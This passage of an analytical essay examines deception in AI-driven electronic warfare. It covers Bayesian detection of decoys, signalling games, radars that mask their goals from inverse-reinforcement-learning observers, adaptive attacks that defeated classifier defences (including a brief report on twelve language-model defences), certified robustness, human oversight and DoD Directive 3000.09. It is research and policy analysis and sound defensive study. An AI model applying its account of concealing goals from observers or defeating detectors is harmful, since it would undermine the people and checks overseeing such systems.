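The ratio is far from 1 when the evidence is informative. Their software generates possible enemy plans, turns them into a Bayesian network (a diagram of events joined by conditional probabilities) and ranks the possible observations by this ratio. An analyst can use the ranking to decide which observations are worth collecting, and an opponent can use it to decide which ones to hide or fake.

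The list often includes expected events that did not happen. McNaught (2011), in *Detecting Deception Within a Probabilistic Modelling Framework*, found that adding this negative evidence improved this kind of analysis. People tend to neglect negative evidence, and a receiver that processes only the pulses it detects misses it too.

The system also has to distinguish deception from ordinary faults. Stech and Elsässer call a broken sensor or a dishonest informant "local" deception, and a coordinated effort by the opponent "global" deception. The two can look identical in a single observation, as fog and a smokescreen do in one photograph. They differ over time, because faults in different sensors seldom support the same false conclusion. An opponent has to make all the sensor readings support one, and that consistency can reveal the deception.

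R. V. Jones, Britain's scientific intelligence chief in the Second World War, suggested two further checks, which Stech and Elsässer adopt. The first is to examine the spread of the data as well as the average, since invented data often vary too little or in the wrong way. If a real radar's pulse intervals scatter by 2 microseconds and those of a possible copy scatter by 0.3, the difference is suspicious even if the averages match exactly. The second is to run an experiment that forces the opponent to reveal more, such as a feint that a real force would have to respond to.

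### The evidence before Midway

Stech and Elsässer tested their method on the Battle of Midway in June 1942. The Japanese navy planned to seize Midway, expecting to surprise the American aircraft carriers and draw them out. American codebreakers had reconstructed over 90% of the plan, and the carriers were waiting. Meanwhile, American radio operators sent false traffic that convinced the Japanese the carriers were still in the Southwest Pacific.

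The radio traffic looked normal. The useful clue was that Japanese reconnaissance sighted no carriers in the South Pacific after 17 May. If search aircraft had a 20% chance each day of finding carriers that were there, the probability of two weeks without a sighting would have been about 4%. If the carriers had left, two weeks with no sightings would have been almost certain. Together, the radio traffic and the lack of sightings fit deception much better than they fit carriers in the South Pacific.

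Stech and Elsässer assigned a prior of 70% to the Japanese planners' favoured explanation, that the American fleet was surprised and would respond as planned, and 9% to an ambush. They then added the evidence that the Japanese had at each date.

| American course of action | April | May | 3 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprised, responds as planned | 69% | 29% | under 2% |
| Surprised, does not respond | 20% | 1% | under 1% |
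| Not surprised, waits in ambush | 10% | 70% | 98% |

These figures are much less impressive than they look. Stech and Elsässer knew who had won, chose the evidence and set the probabilities themselves. When they simply counted the 18 pieces of evidence for and against each explanation, the result was close. Nine supported an ambush and seven counted against it, while eight supported the planners' favourite and nine counted against it. To raise the probability of an ambush from 9% to 98%, the evidence must multiply the odds by about 500. Eighteen independent items would do that if each favoured an ambush by only about 1.4 to 1. If the items overlapped so much that they were worth only six independent ones, the same ratios would put the probability of an ambush at about 44%.

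Even 44% would have been reason to search harder before sailing, so the case supports using the method to keep an unwelcome explanation in view. It does not show how often the method would raise the same suspicion about an honest opponent. The method is also harder to apply in an autonomous system, because the Japanese had weeks and a staff, while a receiver has milliseconds. People would have to write most of the receiver's hypotheses and probabilities before the mission.

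### When does lying pay?

A prior based on past rates of deception doesn't account for an opponent who decides how often to lie, partly by watching how others respond. Economists study such situations as signalling games, in which a sender knows something that a receiver does not and chooses a signal. The receiver sees only the signal and chooses an action. Each side's best choice depends on what the other is likely to do.

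Suppose an opponent has 100 sites, five of them with real missile batteries whose radars must transmit to work. He can put a decoy transmitter at any of the other 95. An aircraft that detects a radar can detour, for a loss of 1 unit, or fly on, for an average loss of 10 units if the battery is real and none if it is a decoy. Flying on is better when fewer than 10% of the radars are real.

With ten decoys, a third of the radars are real, so the aircraft should always detour, and the opponent gains by adding decoys. With 95 decoys, only 5% are real, so the aircraft should always fly on, and the decoys are wasted. The two sides are in balance at 45 decoys, when exactly 10% of the radars are real. If a decoy costs the opponent 2 units and each detour is worth 10 to him, the aircraft must also detour 20% of the time, because he would add decoys if it detoured more often and remove them if it detoured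 less.

In this balance, 90% of the radar signals are false. That prior comes from the costs, not from any record of past behaviour. If the aircraft's software treated every signal as real, the opponent would use all 95 decoys, and the prior would rise to 95%.

A detector can also deter the opponent from using decoys. If the aircraft could expose more than 80% of them, each one would earn the opponent less than 2 units even if the aircraft believed everything else, and he would stop using them. Most of the remaining alarms would then be false, because few decoys would be left to find. An engineer who judged the detector by those alarms might conclude that it was useless and remove it, and the decoys would return. Making decoys more expensive has a similar effect. If each one cost more than 10 units, the opponent would never gain by using them, and the aircraft could believe every radar.

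The example assumes that each side knows the other's costs and has had time to adjust. Both assumptions may be false in a first encounter. The result also concerns rates over many encounters, so a crew cannot use it to determine whether the radar ahead is real.

### Inferring what a radar wants

In 2020, Krishnamurthy applied inverse reinforcement learning to radar to estimate an opponent's costs and aims from his actions. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) gives a fuller account and begins with a test of whether the radar is pursuing any consistent goal. The test comes from economics, where researchers infer what shoppers prefer from what they buy at different prices.

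In one of his examples, an observer flies several drones near a radar that divides its time among them. Each drone has a receiver that estimates the share of time βᵢ that the radar spends on it. The drones' manoeuvres set a "price" αᵢ for each, which depends on how precisely the radar can predict that drone's position. The radar is a utility maximiser if each choice is the best it can afford:

maximise U(β), subject to α₁β₁ + α₂β₂ + … ≤ 1

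The observer knows the prices but not the goal U. Suppose the prices of two drones are (1, 2) and the radar gives them shares (0.2, 0.4) of its time, which costs exactly 1. When the prices change to (2, 1), the radar chooses (0.4, 0.2), which also costs 1. At each set of prices, the other choice would have cost only 0.8. The radar must therefore have preferred the first choice to the second at the first prices and the second to the first at the second prices, which no consistent goal can explain.

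If the radar had instead chosen (0.4, 0.3) and then (0.3, 0.4), each choice would have cost 1.1 at the other time's prices, which is over the budget. The choices therefore do not conflict, and a consistent goal may exist.

Afriat's theorem extends this reasoning to any number of observations. A goal that explains all of them exists if and only if there are numbers φₖ and λₖ > 0 such that

φₛ − φₖ − λₖ · αₖ·(βₛ − βₖ) ≤ 0 for every pair of observations *k* and *s*

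For 50 observations, the test has about 2,500 linear conditions on 100 unknowns, which an ordinary computer can check quickly. Any solution also supplies a possible goal. Usually many goals fit, because the choices reveal an order of preference but not its strength. Krishnamurthy therefore keeps all the possible goals and uses them to predict which responses to a new manoeuvre would be consistent with the old ones.

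Such a prediction could help expose a decoy. A transmitter that plays a recording will not shift its attention when a drone turns sharply. But an old radar with a fixed scan will not either, so a lack of response is better evidence that a radar is not adaptive than that it is fake. The basic test also assumes that the observer measures the radar's choices perfectly and knows its constraint. With noisy measurements, the test becomes statistical and sometimes gives the wrong answer.

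Newer methods try to work during an encounter. *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) simulated a radar chasing a target in three dimensions while the target kept updating its estimate of the radar's goal. It tested the learned goal by giving it to a simulated radar and measuring how well that radar located targets. *Inverse Stochastic Filtering for Inverse Cognition in Counter-adversarial systems* (2026) covers the further step of estimating what the opponent has inferred. An aircraft knows its own position and can observe how a radar responds, so it can try to infer the radar's estimate of that position. This would partly answer Haigh's question about whether the jamming worked, unless the radar's operators were faking its responses.

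### A radar that hides its goal

*How can a Radar Mask its Cognition?* examines how a radar might act this way. Each possible goal satisfies the observer's conditions by some margin, and the observer is more confident in goals with larger margins. The radar chooses actions that shrink its true goal's margin by a set fraction while giving up as little performance as possible. That fraction ranges from zero, where the radar makes its best choices and hides nothing, to one, where its true goal barely satisfies the conditions.

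In simulations with 50 rounds of probing, small losses in performance were enough to greatly reduce the margin. The departures from the best choices needed for concealment depended strongly on the goal, and for the same effect they were about ten times smaller for one goal than for another.

The true goal still satisfies the conditions, though only just, so an observer who keeps the whole set of possible goals will still have the right one in it. The observer's predictions will be vaguer as a result, but picking a single goal from the middle of the set would probably give the wrong one. The study also assumes that the observer does not know about the masking. An observer who suspected it might give more weight to goals near the edge of the set, and the radar might then move its true goal back towards the middle. The researchers leave that contest to future work, partly because it may have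 no single stable solution.

### Detectors that the opponent has studied

Computer scientists have run a similar contest over classifiers since about 2014, mostly with photographs. One group publishes a way to detect or resist computed disturbances, and another designs an adaptive attack, meaning one made with knowledge of which defence is in use. Carlini and Wagner's *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) defeated all ten detectors it examined. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner's *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine newly published defences. Seven made attacks hard to compute without making the classifier much more robust, and the paper defeated six of those completely and one partly. By 2020, designers knew that they should test against adaptive attacks, yet *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues)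 defeated thirteen more defences, many of whose designers had attempted such tests.

The pattern has continued with language models. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues reported in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) that adaptive attacks overcame twelve recent defences, most of them more than 90% of the time, although the original papers for most of these defences had reported almost no successful attacks.

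These studies use different kinds of data from radar pulses, and their attackers can often try many times and see each result. An opponent in the field gets fewer attempts and less feedback, but he can rehearse against his own copy of a similar system. It is safest to treat a detection rate measured against uninformed attackers as an upper limit on the rate against informed ones.

Research on radio classifiers has followed a similar course, a few years behind. Sadeghi and Larsson's *Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning Based Radio Signal Classification* (2019) found computed disturbances far more damaging than conventional jamming. *Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers* (2022), by Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues, found that such attacks failed if the attacker ignored how the path to the receiver alters a signal, but worked if the attacker accounted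 for it. Knowing the path is difficult in the field, though an opponent may be able to estimate it. Few radio defences have been tested against an attack designed specifically for them. Yang and Sahay's test of 15 networks, for example, used a disturbance computed from only one.

### Adversarial training and certified limits

Adversarial training is the defence that has survived best. Instead of training only on ordinary signals, engineers search for the most harmful small disturbance to each training signal and train the classifier to give the right label anyway:

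minimise over θ: average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here θ stands for the classifier's weights, L is the training loss and ε limits the size of the disturbance δ. Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2018) set out this approach in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. On a standard set of small photographs, their network labelled 87% of ordinary images correctly and about 46% of images altered by a strong attack. An ordinary network labels about 95% of the unaltered images correctly, but almost none of the altered ones. The method therefore lowers accuracy on unaltered images and takes much longer to train, and it protects less well against disturbances that the engineers did not include.

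A certified defence replaces the search for attacks with a proof. In randomised smoothing, the system adds random noise to a signal many times, classifies every noisy copy and reports the most common label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter showed in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) that no disturbance smaller than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the answer, where σ is the size of the added noise, p is the share of copies that get the winning label and Φ⁻¹ converts that share into a number of standard deviations. The proof covers every attacker, including one who knows the method. Kim and colleagues proposed a defence of this kind for radio.

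The guarantee covers only disturbances that are weak in radio terms. Take a signal of 128 samples with an average power of 1, noise of σ = 0.5 and a winning share of 90%. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, so R is 0.64. The largest covered disturbance has a total energy of 0.64², or 0.41, about 1/300 of the signal's 128. To get this guarantee, the classifier has to work with added noise at a quarter of the signal's power. An opponent with a reasonably strong transmitter could easily exceed the limit, and the proof doesn't cover what happens then.

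Both methods ensure that a small change to a signal does not change its label, but neither addresses deception by imitation. A perfect copy of a fishing boat's radar signal contains no change, so a certified classifier will label it as a fishing boat's radar, with a proof that the label is stable.

### What GARD produced

In 2019 the US defence research agency DARPA announced the Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) programme. It sought defences that would work against broad classes of attack, because defences built for one attack kept failing against the next. In 2021 its researchers released several public tools. Armory is a testbed that runs attacks and defences against each other under repeatable conditions. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, which IBM had begun earlier, is a software library of attacks and defences. APRICOT is a collection of about 1,000 photographs,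 taken in ordinary surroundings, of printed patches designed to mislead object detectors. Google also contributed teaching material on how to test defences properly. In 2024 DARPA began passing the results to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office.

These tools make it harder for a designer to claim success from a weak test, the recurring fault in the earlier studies. They don't provide the guarantee in the programme's name. Most of the work concerned images, video and speech, so an electronic-warfare team would have to supply its own signals, propagation effects and realistic attackers.

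### Provoked distrust

An opponent who knows that a system looks for deception can also try to make it reject the truth. Stech and Elsässer describe a tactic called the "double play", in which the deceiver lets the victim see weak, suspicious-looking evidence for the correct explanation, so that the victim dismisses that explanation and holds more firmly to the wrong one. In a related tactic, the deceiver displays real features so conspicuously that they look staged. Stech and Elsässer list American radio traffic near Hawaii on 1–3 June, before the Battle of Midway, as a possible double play. The traffic was a true sign of where the carriers were, but they do not show that the Americans meant it to look suspicious.

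An opponent can make a system reject genuine signals by adding a flaw that it associates with false ones. Suppose 60% of false signals contain a certain recording flaw, compared with 5% of genuine ones. If 10% of signals are false, finding the flaw raises the probability that a signal is false to 57%. Now suppose the opponent adds the flaw to 60% of his genuine signals too. The flaw is then equally common in both, so finding it leaves the probability at 10%. A system that still uses the old figure of 5% will reject real radars, as the opponent intended. The flaw is good evidence only if the opponent cannot add it to genuine signals, or would lose too much by doing so.

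The opponent can also manipulate the system's prior, its estimate of how likely a type of signal is to be real before it checks a particular one. If he transmits many crude fakes of one missile radar, a system that counts them may learn that most signals of that type are false and then doubt the real one. Counting crude and convincing signals separately would limit the damage, since finding 50 bad copies is weak evidence about the next signal that passes every check. He might also interfere with a working sensor until the system marks it as unreliable.

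Stech and Elsässer suggest scrutinizing the evidence that discredits a signal as closely as the signal itself. That evidence may arrive at too convenient a time, come in bursts, or be unnaturally uniform. An opponent can also fake the signs of a fake, so this scrutiny could go on for ever. At some point the system has to rely on evidence that is hard to produce, such as a physical object seen by a different kind of sensor. It also helps to treat a doubtful signal as unexplained, because doubt about a report that a missile battery is present is not evidence that the site is empty.

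### Does AI change the contest?

An opponent who wants to be believed does not change the problem in kind, according to Tangredi (2021), a retired US Navy captain, in *Sun Tzu Versus AI*, an article in the US Naval Institute's magazine *Proceedings*. He argues that victory depends on whether information is valid, and that AI processes information faster without making it more valid. He calls AI "a data spotlight in a world full of mirrors". He says much commercial AI came from businesses that could assume their data were mostly honest, and that military systems adapted from it inherit that assumption. For example, someone who never plays tennis can click on racquets in an online shop until its software classes him as a tennis player, and only a sensor that detected whether he played on a court could correct the mistake.

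Tangredi also thinks that the United States drew the wrong lesson from recent wars. Iraq, Serbia and the Taliban could not deceive U.S. sensor networks at the operational level, but China and Russia may be able to. He wants the Pentagon to ask of any AI system whether its data will be available in a contested environment, whether it helps when some of the data are missing or wrong, and whether its designers can make it anticipate deception. He also wants spending on sensors to match or exceed spending on AI.

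The opposing view is that AI strengthens deception. RAND's *Military Deception* (2019), a commentary first published by War on the Rocks, argues that AI may help "hiders" as much as "finders", or more, because it makes faking much easier. It disputes the common belief that information technology must favour finders. The U.S. Naval Institute has also published an argument that navies should revive the idea behind dazzle camouflage, the painted patterns that made it hard for submarine crews to judge a ship's heading, and use it against image-classification algorithms.

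Deception will continue on both views, and Small Wars Journal (2025) concludes the same from the wars in Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine. The views differ on whether the balance between the sides will shift. Tangredi's general claim is persuasive, since a decoy radar fools a classifier for much the same reason that it fools a human operator. But he understates one difference, which is that a thousand aircraft with the same software share a blind spot that two human operators might not. An opponent who obtains one copy of the software can search for that blind spot in private, and a deception that works once may then work on every aircraft until somebody changes the software.

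His solution is also less convincing than his account of the problem. He criticises military leaders for once being confident that more sensors would eliminate deception, yet his own main recommendation is more sensors. Extra sensors will help only if they fail for different reasons.

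## What should the system do once it doubts?

A system that doubts a signal can act anyway, do nothing, look again, switch to simpler rules, stop learning or ask a person. These responses need different amounts of time, communications and knowledge.

| Response | Time | Communications | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act anyway | Almost none | None | A calibrated probability and the cost of each kind of mistake |
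| Abstain | None, though a real threat continues to develop | None | What happens if the threat is real |
| Look again | Milliseconds for more pulses, minutes for a view from another angle | None for its own sensors, a link for anyone else's | Which measurement would separate the possible explanations |
| Use simpler rules | Almost none | None | Rules that people wrote and tested beforehand |
| Stop learning | None | None | Which signals are suspect |
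| Ask an operator | Seconds to minutes | A working link, which the opponent may be jamming | Something the operator knows and the system doesn't |

### When acting pays

Suppose acting on a real threat gains 1 unit and acting on a false one loses 4, perhaps because the system would jam a friendly radar. If the threat is real with probability *p*, acting yields on average

p · 1 − (1 − p) · 4 = 5p − 4

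This is positive only when *p* is above 80%. At 70%, acting yields −0.5 and abstaining yields 0, so abstaining is better.

The rule works only if the probability is calibrated. The Air Force's target-recognition program reported about 90% confidence but was right about 25% of the time. It would have passed the 80% threshold and lost an average of 2.75 units per action.

Abstaining yields 0 only if ignoring a real threat costs nothing. If it costs M, and G and C are the gain from a correct action and the loss from a false one, acting is better than abstaining when

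p > C / (G + C + M)

With G = 1 and C = 4, the threshold is 80% if M is 0, 50% if M is 3, and 20% if M is 15. An aircraft should therefore need much less evidence to evade a possible missile radar than to jam a possible surveillance radar. Selective prediction uses a single threshold, which is too crude for this. People have to set the values for each response before the mission, because the system can't learn from a pulse how much a friendly radar is worth.

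### The value of a second look

When the system is 70% sure that a signal is a threat, and ignoring a threat carries no penalty, it may do better by looking again. Suppose a second look is right 90% of the time, for real and false threats alike, and the delay loses 0.2 units. Of 100 such signals, 70 are real threats and 30 are false. The second look confirms 63 of the real ones and wrongly confirms 3 of the false ones. The system acts only on those 66, gaining 1 unit for each real threat and losing 4 for each false one, which comes to 63 − 3 × 4 = 51 units, or 0.51 per signal. Subtracting the 0.2 lost to delay leaves 0.31.

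A shorter deadline can reverse this. If the delay penalty is 0.6 because the aircraft is already close to the radar, looking again yields −0.09, and the system should abstain. If it had started at 90% instead of 70%, acting at once would yield 0.5, and a second look would yield 0.77 minus the delay penalty. The system should then look again only if the penalty is below 0.27, and otherwise act immediately.

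Having less time can also make the look less accurate. If a hurried look is right only 60% of the time, a positive result raises the probability from 70% to about 78%, which is still below the 80% threshold. The system would abstain whatever the look showed, so looking would not help.

The calculation also assumes that whatever fooled the first look won't fool the second. If the false threats are decoys that fool the second look half the time, it confirms 15 of the 30, and looking again yields −0.17. Against decoys, the second look should therefore use a different kind of sensor.

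When there is no time for a second look, a smaller action may be better than acting fully or not at all. Turning slightly away might gain 0.4 if the threat is real and lose 0.5 if it is false. If the threat has a 70% chance of being real, the expected gain is 0.13, which is better than abstaining or taking a second look at a loss of 0.6.

### Fallback modes

A system that no longer trusts its usual way of working can switch to a simpler fallback mode. A navigation unit can ignore the satellites and rely on its accelerometers and gyroscopes. A good aircraft unit drifts by one or two kilometres an hour, so this works well for several minutes but poorly for a long flight. A jammer that can't identify a radar can stop looking for the ideal technique and transmit noise on the radar's frequency.

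A classifier in doubt can stop trying to name the radar and instead apply an engineer's rule, such as treating any beam as a threat if it stays on the aircraft rather than sweeping past. This rule needs no library entry, so it can work on a mode that nobody has recorded. But it will miss radars that track an aircraft while they continue to sweep.

Simple rules are easier to test than a neural network, but they are also easier for an opponent to learn. If strange signals always trigger the fallback mode, an opponent can send them whenever that mode is to their advantage, which is a form of provoked distrust. The system also needs a rule for leaving the fallback mode. If it switches modes whenever its doubt crosses 50%, small fluctuations around that level will make it switch repeatedly. Engineers can avoid this by using two thresholds, such as 50% for entering the fallback mode and 30% for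 leaving it.

As a fallback for training, the system can stop learning, and it can combine this with any other response. But if the signal was a genuine new mode, the system will be no better at recognizing it next time, unless it has quarantined the recording for an analyst to check.

### Asking an operator

A missile flying at 1,000 metres a second from a launcher 30 kilometres away arrives in 30 seconds. If the system takes 5 seconds to recognise its doubt, the link takes 1 second each way and the operator needs 15 seconds to decide, 8 seconds remain for a response. If the launcher were 20 kilometres away, the operator's answer would arrive 2 seconds after the missile. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports a warning about the same problem from a hearing in Washington that September.

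The system also needs an instruction for when the operator doesn't answer, and whoever writes that instruction makes the operator's decision in advance. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* relays a Ukrainian drone developer's June 2026 claim that ten drones that had lost their communications link used onboard AI to identify and attack targets. An instruction to break off would have been safer for bystanders, but it would also have let an opponent defeat the drones with a jammer.

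An operator who sees only the system's label and its confidence has little to add. When the system asks for help, it should give the competing explanations, the reason for its doubt, the time left and what it will do if nobody replies. An operator who knows from other intelligence that a particular warship is in port can then rule out an explanation that the system could not.

### Too much doubt

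Even if acting is beneficial on average whenever a threat is more than 80% likely to be real, a cautious designer might set the threshold at 95%. The system would then ignore every signal with a 90% chance of being a real threat, although acting on each would gain 0.5 units on average. These losses are easy to overlook because a missed opportunity often leaves no record, while a mistaken attack leads to an investigation.

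Passing every doubt to a person doesn't solve the problem. If a system identifies 10,000 signals an hour and refers 5% of them, the operator receives 500 questions. At 20 seconds each, one operator needs nearly three hours to answer them, and can keep up with at most 180 an hour, or 1.8% of the signals.

People also learn to ignore alarms that are often wrong. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton tested this in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability* (1995). They gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were genuine, depending on the group. About 90% of the students responded to roughly the share of alarms they expected to be genuine. A crew that did the same with a deception detector whose alarms are right 16% of the time would respond to about one alarm in six. If the crew couldn't tell which alarms were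 genuine, it would ignore about five real deceptions in six.

An aid that is wrong too often can be worse than none. Wickens and Dixon (2007), in *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, combined the results of 20 studies and estimated that people did better without an aid when its reliability was below about 70%. That figure is an average over varied tasks, so it is a warning to designers and not a standard for a radar-warning receiver.

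### How people use stated confidence

Showing a machine's confidence can help people decide when to overrule it. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids by Presenting Dynamic System Confidence Information* (2006), McGuirl and Sarter tested an aid for detecting and handling ice on an aircraft. Two groups of 15 instructor pilots flew 28 approaches each in a simulator. One group knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the other saw its confidence change during the flight. The second group had significantly fewer ice-related stalls, and its pilots were more likely to reverse their first response when it didn't work.

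*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) reports a second, less encouraging experiment, in which people recruited online predicted from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants who saw the AI's confidence followed its predictions more when that confidence was high, as they should have, but the final decisions were no more accurate. One likely reason is that the participants knew little that the AI did not, so they were no better than the AI on the cases it found hard. The pilots had information the AI lacked, because they could feel how the aircraft responded.

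People can also miss problems that a usually reliable machine fails to report. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight, some with an automated aid and some without. When the aid failed to announce an event that the instruments showed, students with the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without one.

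*From Reliability to Fit* (2026), by Pfaff, who directs a research department at the US Army War College, cites similar findings. It takes up an argument by John Zerilli and colleagues that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop paying attention and lose the skill to step in. On this view, a system that asks for help once a month may get a worse answer than one that asks every day. Occasional test questions with known answers could keep operators in practice, though they would take up some of the operators' time.

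### Directive 3000.09

Defense Department Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012, is the main US policy on weapons that select and attack targets without further human action. As of March 2026, its latest update was from January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered another update within 90 days and a review every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* put the deadline in early September, and in July Just Security described the update as pending. The 2023 text therefore applied for at least the first half of 2026 but may since have been replaced.

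The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires testing to give sufficient confidence that a weapon will work in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt. The weapon must also complete each engagement within the time, area and other limits that its commander intended. If it can't, it must use one of two of the six responses to doubt, either ending the engagement or getting more input from an operator before continuing.

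That requirement helps only if the system notices that something is wrong. A weapon completely fooled by a decoy may find what it takes for its target where it expected, on time and inside the permitted area, and carry on. The directive sets no minimum level of confidence. It lists jamming, spoofing, decoys and unanticipated situations among the causes of failure, so its requirement to minimise failures covers deception as well as faults. It also says that minimising failures does not mean "never engaging targets", which rules out a weapon that doubts too much to be useful.

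A weapon that retrains itself in flight would be hard to reconcile with the directive, which requires appropriate further testing of any changes made after the first operational tests. A version also needs a new review if its algorithms or the countermeasures it is expected to face differ substantially from what senior officials approved. The directive instead calls for proof that people can reprogram the weapon quickly.

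How the directive applies to an electronic-warfare system depends on what the system does with its conclusions. The directive does not cover unarmed platforms or systems that aren't weapons, so a receiver that only listens is probably outside it. An autonomous weapon that uses non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment is covered but does not need the senior review. Jamming a radar seems to fit that exemption. If the same software chose the radar as a missile's target without an operator, the system would need the review unless another exemption applied. CSIS wants the definition of an autonomous weapon to include software that selects targets and directs other weapons, which would settle some of these cases.

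The directive restricts how the Pentagon builds such weapons more than which ones it may build. Michael Horowitz, the official who presented the update, said it does not prohibit any particular weapon system (Breaking Defense, 2023). Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the directive still allows waivers of the senior review and leaves key terms ambiguous. In June 2026 a Senate committee approved a bill with its own rules for autonomous weapons. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that these rules stress human judgement while urging the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

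Someone also has to carry out a written requirement. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use, and three did not know whether anyone would continue to monitor the system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The survey concerned guidelines from 2021 that are separate from the directive, and some projects were at an early stage. But the directive also requires monitoring for changes in a weapon's environment and data inputs, and if nobody does that monitoring, an opponent could change his methods unnoticed.

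### Should machines learn from an enemy's signals at all?

In a 2018 white paper, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, advises militaries to avoid machine learning that is exposed to an adversary's input until they understand the attacks better and can defend against them. It argues that opponents can fool classifiers, copy them or poison their training, and that classifiers do not detect when an input is unusual. If drones run identical software, an opponent who takes control of one may be able to take control of them all. EFF also fears that automated systems on opposing sides could react to each other and accidentally start or escalate a conflict. It recommends using machine learning for logistics, maintenance and defensive cybersecurity instead.

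The paper is old for this field, but adaptive attacks still succeeded in 2025, so its condition remains unmet. Even so, its advice is very hard to apply to electronic warfare, where the opponent's signals are the main input and much of the training data. Following it would mean going back to libraries and rules written by people. That would remove the threat of backdoors and of computed disturbances aimed at neural networks, but it would not help against decoys or wartime modes that no one has recorded.

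Haigh takes nearly the opposite view. Shephard Media's *Fast decisions from cognitive electronic warfare technology may be crucial to spectrum* reports her warning at an industry event that new emitters "can be lethal in sub-minute time frames". She criticised people who say they will never let AI make decisions in the field, and noted that the Kalman filter is itself a form of machine learning. She would have the system learn during the mission, because a minute is too short to send a recording home and wait for new software.

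The comparison with the Kalman filter is only partly fair. The filter updates its estimates by a rule that engineers fixed and tested, whereas a classifier that retrains itself changes the rule. Homeland Security News Wire raises this objection to all weapons that learn after deployment. Tests show how a system performs in known conditions, but the results may no longer hold once the system has changed. Haigh's argument is strongest for jamming and evasion, where false alarms do little harm. It is much weaker for firing a missile, because the same speed would leave no time to find out that the system had learned something false.

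Pfaff accepts reliability as a basis for trusting software that identifies objects, because people can in principle check its answers. Plans and judgements of the enemy's intent often can't be checked this way, so he wants designers to ask whether the people and machines together notice what matters, form plausible explanations and revise them as evidence arrives. The system should show its uncertainty, and the staff should treat it as a reason to investigate.

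Pfaff's *Fighting with Data* (2026) gives an example in which software flags a group of armoured vehicles as too scattered for defence and too irregular for attack. Soldiers suspect a feint, or a formation protecting something valuable such as an air-defence unit, and tell the software to look for radio signals and supply vehicles that would fit either explanation. The software updates its analysis as new data come in. This is close to the analysis of competing hypotheses, with a machine doing much of the searching.

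Pfaff's distinction is less clear in electronic warfare, where even a simple label may never be checked. He also writes about command posts, where staff can discuss an anomaly, and he reports no trial of the measures he proposes. His approach suits slower decisions, such as whether to send a strike past a possible missile site, but it would not help a receiver that has two seconds to respond to a missile radar. For the slower decisions, the system should show staff its percentage confidence, the competing explanations, and the observation most likely to distinguish between them.

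## What have tests and combat shown so far?

The confidence percentage a system shows its staff means little until someone checks it against the truth. That check requires at least five measurements: errors among the answers the system accepts, coverage, calibration on changed data, time to detect a deception, and false alarms per hour.

### Measuring doubt

Test reports have to give a system's error rate together with its coverage, the share of signals it labels. Suppose system A labels 950 of 1,000 signals and gets 38 wrong, a 4% error rate at 95% coverage. System B labels 600 and gets 6 wrong, a 1% error rate at 60% coverage. B may not be better at labeling signals, because A might do just as well if it abstained as often, so testers should compare the two at the same coverage.

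A low overall error rate can also hide failures to detect deception. If ten of the 1,000 signals were false and all six of B's errors were among them, B accepted most of the false signals but had an overall error rate of only 0.6%. Testers therefore need to count errors on false signals separately.

Testers need to check calibration on data that differ from the training data in a known way, such as recordings from another receiver or place. The Air Force's target-recognition program was badly overconfident when its sensor changed. Mixing changed data with ordinary data hides this kind of failure. If a program always reports 90% confidence, and is right on 90% of 900 ordinary signals but 25% of 100 signals from a new sensor, it is right on 83.5% of the whole set. Its confidence then looks only 6.5 percentage points too high, although it is 65 points too high for the new sensor.

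Detection time runs from the start of the false signal, and testers have to include the deceptions that the system never detects. If they leave those out, a system that detects five of ten deceptions after 2 seconds and misses the rest has an average detection time of 2 seconds. The share of deceptions it detects before it has to act is more informative than that average. A more sensitive detector is usually faster but raises more false alarms, so a fair comparison of detection times holds the false-alarm rate fixed.

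Counting false alarms by the hour shows what a small percentage means for a crew. A system that judges 10,000 genuine signals an hour with a 1% false-alarm rate raises

10,000 × 0.01 = 100 false alarms an hour

or one every 36 seconds. To raise only one an hour, it would need a rate of 0.01%. Confirming such a low rate takes a lot of data. If a detector raises no alarm on *n* independent genuine signals, testers can be 95% confident only that its rate is below about 3/*n*, so they need about 30,000 signals. Three hours of listening would supply that many, but signals from the same few radars on one afternoon are far from independent.

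### Testing a system that keeps learning

These measurements describe one version of a system, but a cognitive system changes after deployment. Haigh therefore argues in her webinar that testers must validate the learning process "rather than" the finished model, though on her closing slide she asks, more mildly, for assurance of the process and "not just the model". The things she would evaluate include how fast the system learns, how much data it needs, how it copes with surprise, how it performs over time and whether it can determine its own confidence.

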